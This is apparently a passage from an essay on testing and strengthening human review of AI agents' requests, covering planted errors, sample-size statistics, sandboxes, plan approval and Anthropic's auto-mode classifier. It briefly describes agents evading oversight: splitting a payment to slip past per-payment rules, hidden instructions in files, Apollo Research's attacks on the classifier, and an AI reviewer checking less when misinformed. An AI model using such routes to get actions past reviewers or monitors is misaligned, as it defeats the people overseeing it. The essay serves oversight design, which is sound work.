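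A test also works better when neither the reviewer nor the AI can tell it from a real case, but even a recognisable test can expose bad review. Anthropic's paid testers knew that someone was evaluating them and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. When reviewers know they are being evaluated, failing is strong evidence of a problem, but passing is only weak evidence that they review well in their routine work.

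Passing a check on engagement should take the same work as a real review. Drivers could satisfy a steering sensor by nudging the wheel, whether or not they were watching the road. Planted errors can have the same weakness, even when the answer key is correct and reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. If every planted error is a deletion, a reviewer can scan for delete commands and ignore everything else. If she pastes each request into a chatbot, she may pass without reading any of them. An organisation can prevent the scanning by varying the errors, but it needs an occasional supervised session to detect the chatbot use.

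Finally, nobody should use the score as a target, whether for setting reviewers' pay or for training the AI. Airport screening scores do remain useful even though baggage screeners who fall below a target must take remedial training, probably because screeners have few ways to raise their scores except by finding more weapons. A target does more damage where people have an easier way to raise their scores, as when moderators lobbied their auditors. Training an AI on the scores is riskier still. Organizations can still tell reviewers what they missed without setting a target.

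Planted errors come closest to meeting all four conditions, provided that they are inserted by separate software and accompanied by harmless twins. But a signal can meet the conditions and still be of limited use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in AI-written work, recording whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and when the defect was found. A reviewer can hardly game a record of defects that surface in production months later, but that record reaches the company late and omits defects that nobody finds.

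### A programme for ten reviewers

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each make 200 decisions a day about AI agents' requests, or 40,000 decisions in total over 20 working days. The company makes 1% of these requests planted errors, or two per reviewer per day, and adds the same number of harmless twins. Over the 20 days, the team sees 400 planted errors, 40 per reviewer, and the errors and twins together make up 2% of the team's work.

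The team rejects 280 of the 400, a detection rate of 70%. How much the company can conclude from each figure depends on how many tests it is based on.

| Result of 70% for | 95% interval | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team, 400 tests | 65% to 74% | Saying that the team meets a 60% standard and misses an 80% one | Saying who is weak |
| One kind of error, 100 tests | 60% to 78% | Saying that this kind falls short of an 80% standard | Ranking kinds of error that differ by a few points |
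| One reviewer, 40 tests | 55% to 82% | Ruling out a rubber stamp, if she rejects few harmless twins | Setting her pay, ranking her, or saying that she meets a 60% standard |

The team's result is good enough for decisions about the system, such as whether to redesign the prompts or cut the workload. If the company makes such a change and runs the programme for another 20 days, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the team's result from 70% to 79%. For a single reviewer, it would have the same chance only if her result rose from 70% to about 94%.

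Ranking the reviewers would be a mistake, because even if all ten had a true detection rate of 70%, chance alone would typically put about 22 percentage points between the best and worst scores. The company can still act on a very low score. If a reviewer catches 17 or fewer of her 40 planted errors, her interval lies entirely below 60%, which justifies a conversation, a lighter queue or a supervised session. It doesn't justify dismissal, because if all ten reviewers had a true rate of exactly 60%, there would be about a one-in-six chance that at least one of them scored that low. After six months she will have faced 240 planted errors, and the interval for a 70% result will narrow to about 64% to 75%.

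These intervals assume 400 different errors. A company might prefer to write only 40 and show each one to all ten reviewers. That is less work, but the result then depends heavily on which 40 it wrote. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If people catch half the possible errors 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, using only 40 errors widens the team's interval to about 61% to 79%.

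The company can use the rate to estimate how many harmful requests get past the team. If 2 in every 1,000 real requests are harmful, the team sees about 80 in 20 days and lets roughly 20 to 28 through. That estimate holds only while the company keeps planting errors, because planted errors keep reviewers more alert.

Other signals can fill gaps with little extra work. The software can list approvals that took less than the minimum reading time. A colleague can judge one case per reviewer per day without seeing the first decision, for a total of 200 cases. A random sample of 200 would have a less than even chance of including a harmful request, so the colleague should mostly examine rejections and very fast approvals of risky requests. An occasional supervised session would show whether a reviewer who scores well can do so without help from another AI.

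### Fewer and better prompts

If the company had set a standard of 80%, the team's 70% would be a poor result. Testing the reviewers on similar errors in a quiet session will help show whether they lack time, skill or attention. If they lack attention, an obvious remedy is to send them fewer requests.

A company can do that with a sandbox, an isolated area in which an agent's commands can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* quotes Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A similar cut would leave each of the ten reviewers with 32 requests a day instead of 200. But the protection depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly.

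Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who answered 10 prompts blocked no more bad actions than people who answered 18, but 18 is probably too few to cause much fatigue. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated longer sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely, and concluded that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. The rules that decide when to prompt can also miss harmful actions. In one simulated attack, an agent split a large payment into small ones. The attack succeeded every time when the rules applied only to individual payments, and never when they also limited the total.

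Another approach is to assume that people will click carelessly and to limit the consequences. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. With an ordinary prompt, that click gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The redesigned prompt confined each permission to a specific boundary, so a careless click permitted less.

The remedy with the best evidence is putting more facts in the prompt. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, this helped people reject more bad requests but roughly doubled the time they took, so the company would also have to reduce the number of prompts.

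### Approving plans instead of steps

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they think about the plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who revise a plan with the agent and suggest solutions before it starts work. Hossain and colleagues point out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, and a plan can show several related steps together.

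Approving an agent's plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A plan also can't reveal dangers the agent has yet to encounter, such as hidden instructions in a file it will open later. Approving plans is therefore safer when software stops the agent as soon as it departs from the approved plan.

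Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. This suits code on a separate branch, which a developer can discard, but it does not suit payments or messages. The rejection rates do not show whether people catch more harmful actions when they review plans or batches than when they review each step. A company could test this by planting the same errors in each kind of review.

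### Breaks, feedback and practice

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed planted error to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. These responses need different amounts of evidence. A reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors and is tested twice a day will miss at least one on about half of her days. One miss may be reason enough for a short break, since it disrupts little work and vigilance research supports it, but retraining should wait for a pattern of misses.

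There is some direct evidence that feedback helps. After three programming tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks before the feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. They recognised the defect more often in the second round (54% of the time, up from 31%), but made extra checks about equally often in both (92% and 91% of tasks), so an activity log would not have shown the improvement. Every participant received feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

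Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and in 1 of 11 when one flawless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it favours regular feedback over an annual training day.

Practice without the AI is a longer-term remedy. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares reviewers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. Ghanem would also schedule unaided practice. The argument is plausible, but neither source tests the remedy. The company with ten reviewers could test it by giving five of them a weekly unaided session, swapping the groups after a month and comparing detection rates with and without practice.

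### Adding an automated check

Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test, far more than people did. One reason to trust it is that it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent cannot use its explanations to get an action approved. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

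Apollo Research later attacked auto mode by inserting synthetic failures into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. In a set that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond familiar examples.

People may add less to such a check than their detection rate implies. A check that blocks 89% of the 80 harmful requests that the ten reviewers face would leave about nine. If the team caught 70% of those, about three would get through. But Anthropic's testers rejected only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 14% of all dangerous commands. If the team's rate fell in the same proportion, it would catch about 27% of the remaining requests, and about six would get through. That is still fewer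 than the nine with the check alone or the 24 with the team alone.

Reviewers may also relax once they know about the check. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, and in none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but the company should measure its team's detection rate again after adding the check.

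### Ending the claim that a person reviews

If the remedies fail, the organisation should stop saying that a person reviews the AI's work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer has no practical ability to judge independently. Ghanem writes that an operator without the necessary competence, information and time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

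A British company that dropped the claim would have to treat its decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards. Other organisations might have to withdraw the AI or restrict it to actions they can reverse. Ghanem would let an AI act alone within limits set by a named person, who would audit a sample and be able to stop the system. The organisation could then truthfully say that a person sets the limits and answers for the results.

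Sometimes review is not worth its cost because the AI rarely errs. In Lijo's model, checking pays only when the AI's error rate is above a threshold:

break-even error rate = *k* / (*c* − *r*)

Here *k* is the average time to find an error that is present, *c* is the time lost if the error escapes, and *r* is the time to repair an error caught in review. If *k* is 5 minutes, *c* is 600 minutes and *r* is 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below this threshold, someone would have to check 352 pieces of work and find no errors.

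The same formula shows why this argument fails for severe harm. If the harm from an escaped error equals 10,000 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.0008%, and the organisation would need about 360,000 checks that find no error, more than any ordinary audit can supply. For actions that could cause such harm, limiting what the AI can do is more realistic than proving that nobody needs to watch it.

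### Redesign, automate or prove it first

Mitchell and colleagues put the reviewer's needs first. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using an agent reduces the attention and skill needed to supervise it. They say developers should build prompts and displays that support judgement, and employers should provide breaks, remove output targets and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from approval. This approach addresses causes that a reviewer cannot fix herself, and some of its measures, such as rotation, work even when she hasn't noticed that she is tired. But many of the measures are untested with AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

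Anthropic would automate the routine checks and keep people for high-stakes changes to live systems. It has the most direct evidence, since its test had people and software review the same commands. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Among its business customers, those who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive anyway.

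There is less evidence about the work that Anthropic leaves to people. Its study did not measure how well they review high-stakes changes. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, when something may be going badly wrong. The person who then has to decide may not have reviewed a command for weeks, and Bainbridge's work on process operators suggests that they could decide less well for lack of practice.

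Green wants a government to show by experiment, before it adopts an algorithm, that people can oversee that particular algorithm and that using it improves decisions. Researchers would start with lay people in a laboratory, move on to the officials who would use the algorithm, and keep monitoring after its adoption. The agency would publish its case for adoption and submit it to public review.

He places the burden there because nominal review makes a flawed system seem safe and shifts the blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief faulted the investigation rather than the technology, even though the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

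Green proposed his procedure for government algorithms in 2021, and it would be slow for an AI agent that changes every few weeks. A company would have to repeat at least part of the test after each major update, which a standing programme of planted errors makes possible. Good results would not be enough to justify using a system because, as Green points out, an algorithm with an unjust purpose would be unacceptable even if reviewers corrected its mistakes perfectly.

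His burden of proof still seems right wherever an organisation gives human review as the reason its AI is safe. If Anthropic had applied it to permission prompts, it would have measured how often users caught harmful actions before relying on millions of their clicks. The same standard should apply to the high-stakes changes that Anthropic still leaves to people. These changes are so rare that planting errors in daily work would produce results slowly, but a company can rehearse the reviews on a copy of its live system and deliberately include some flawed changes.
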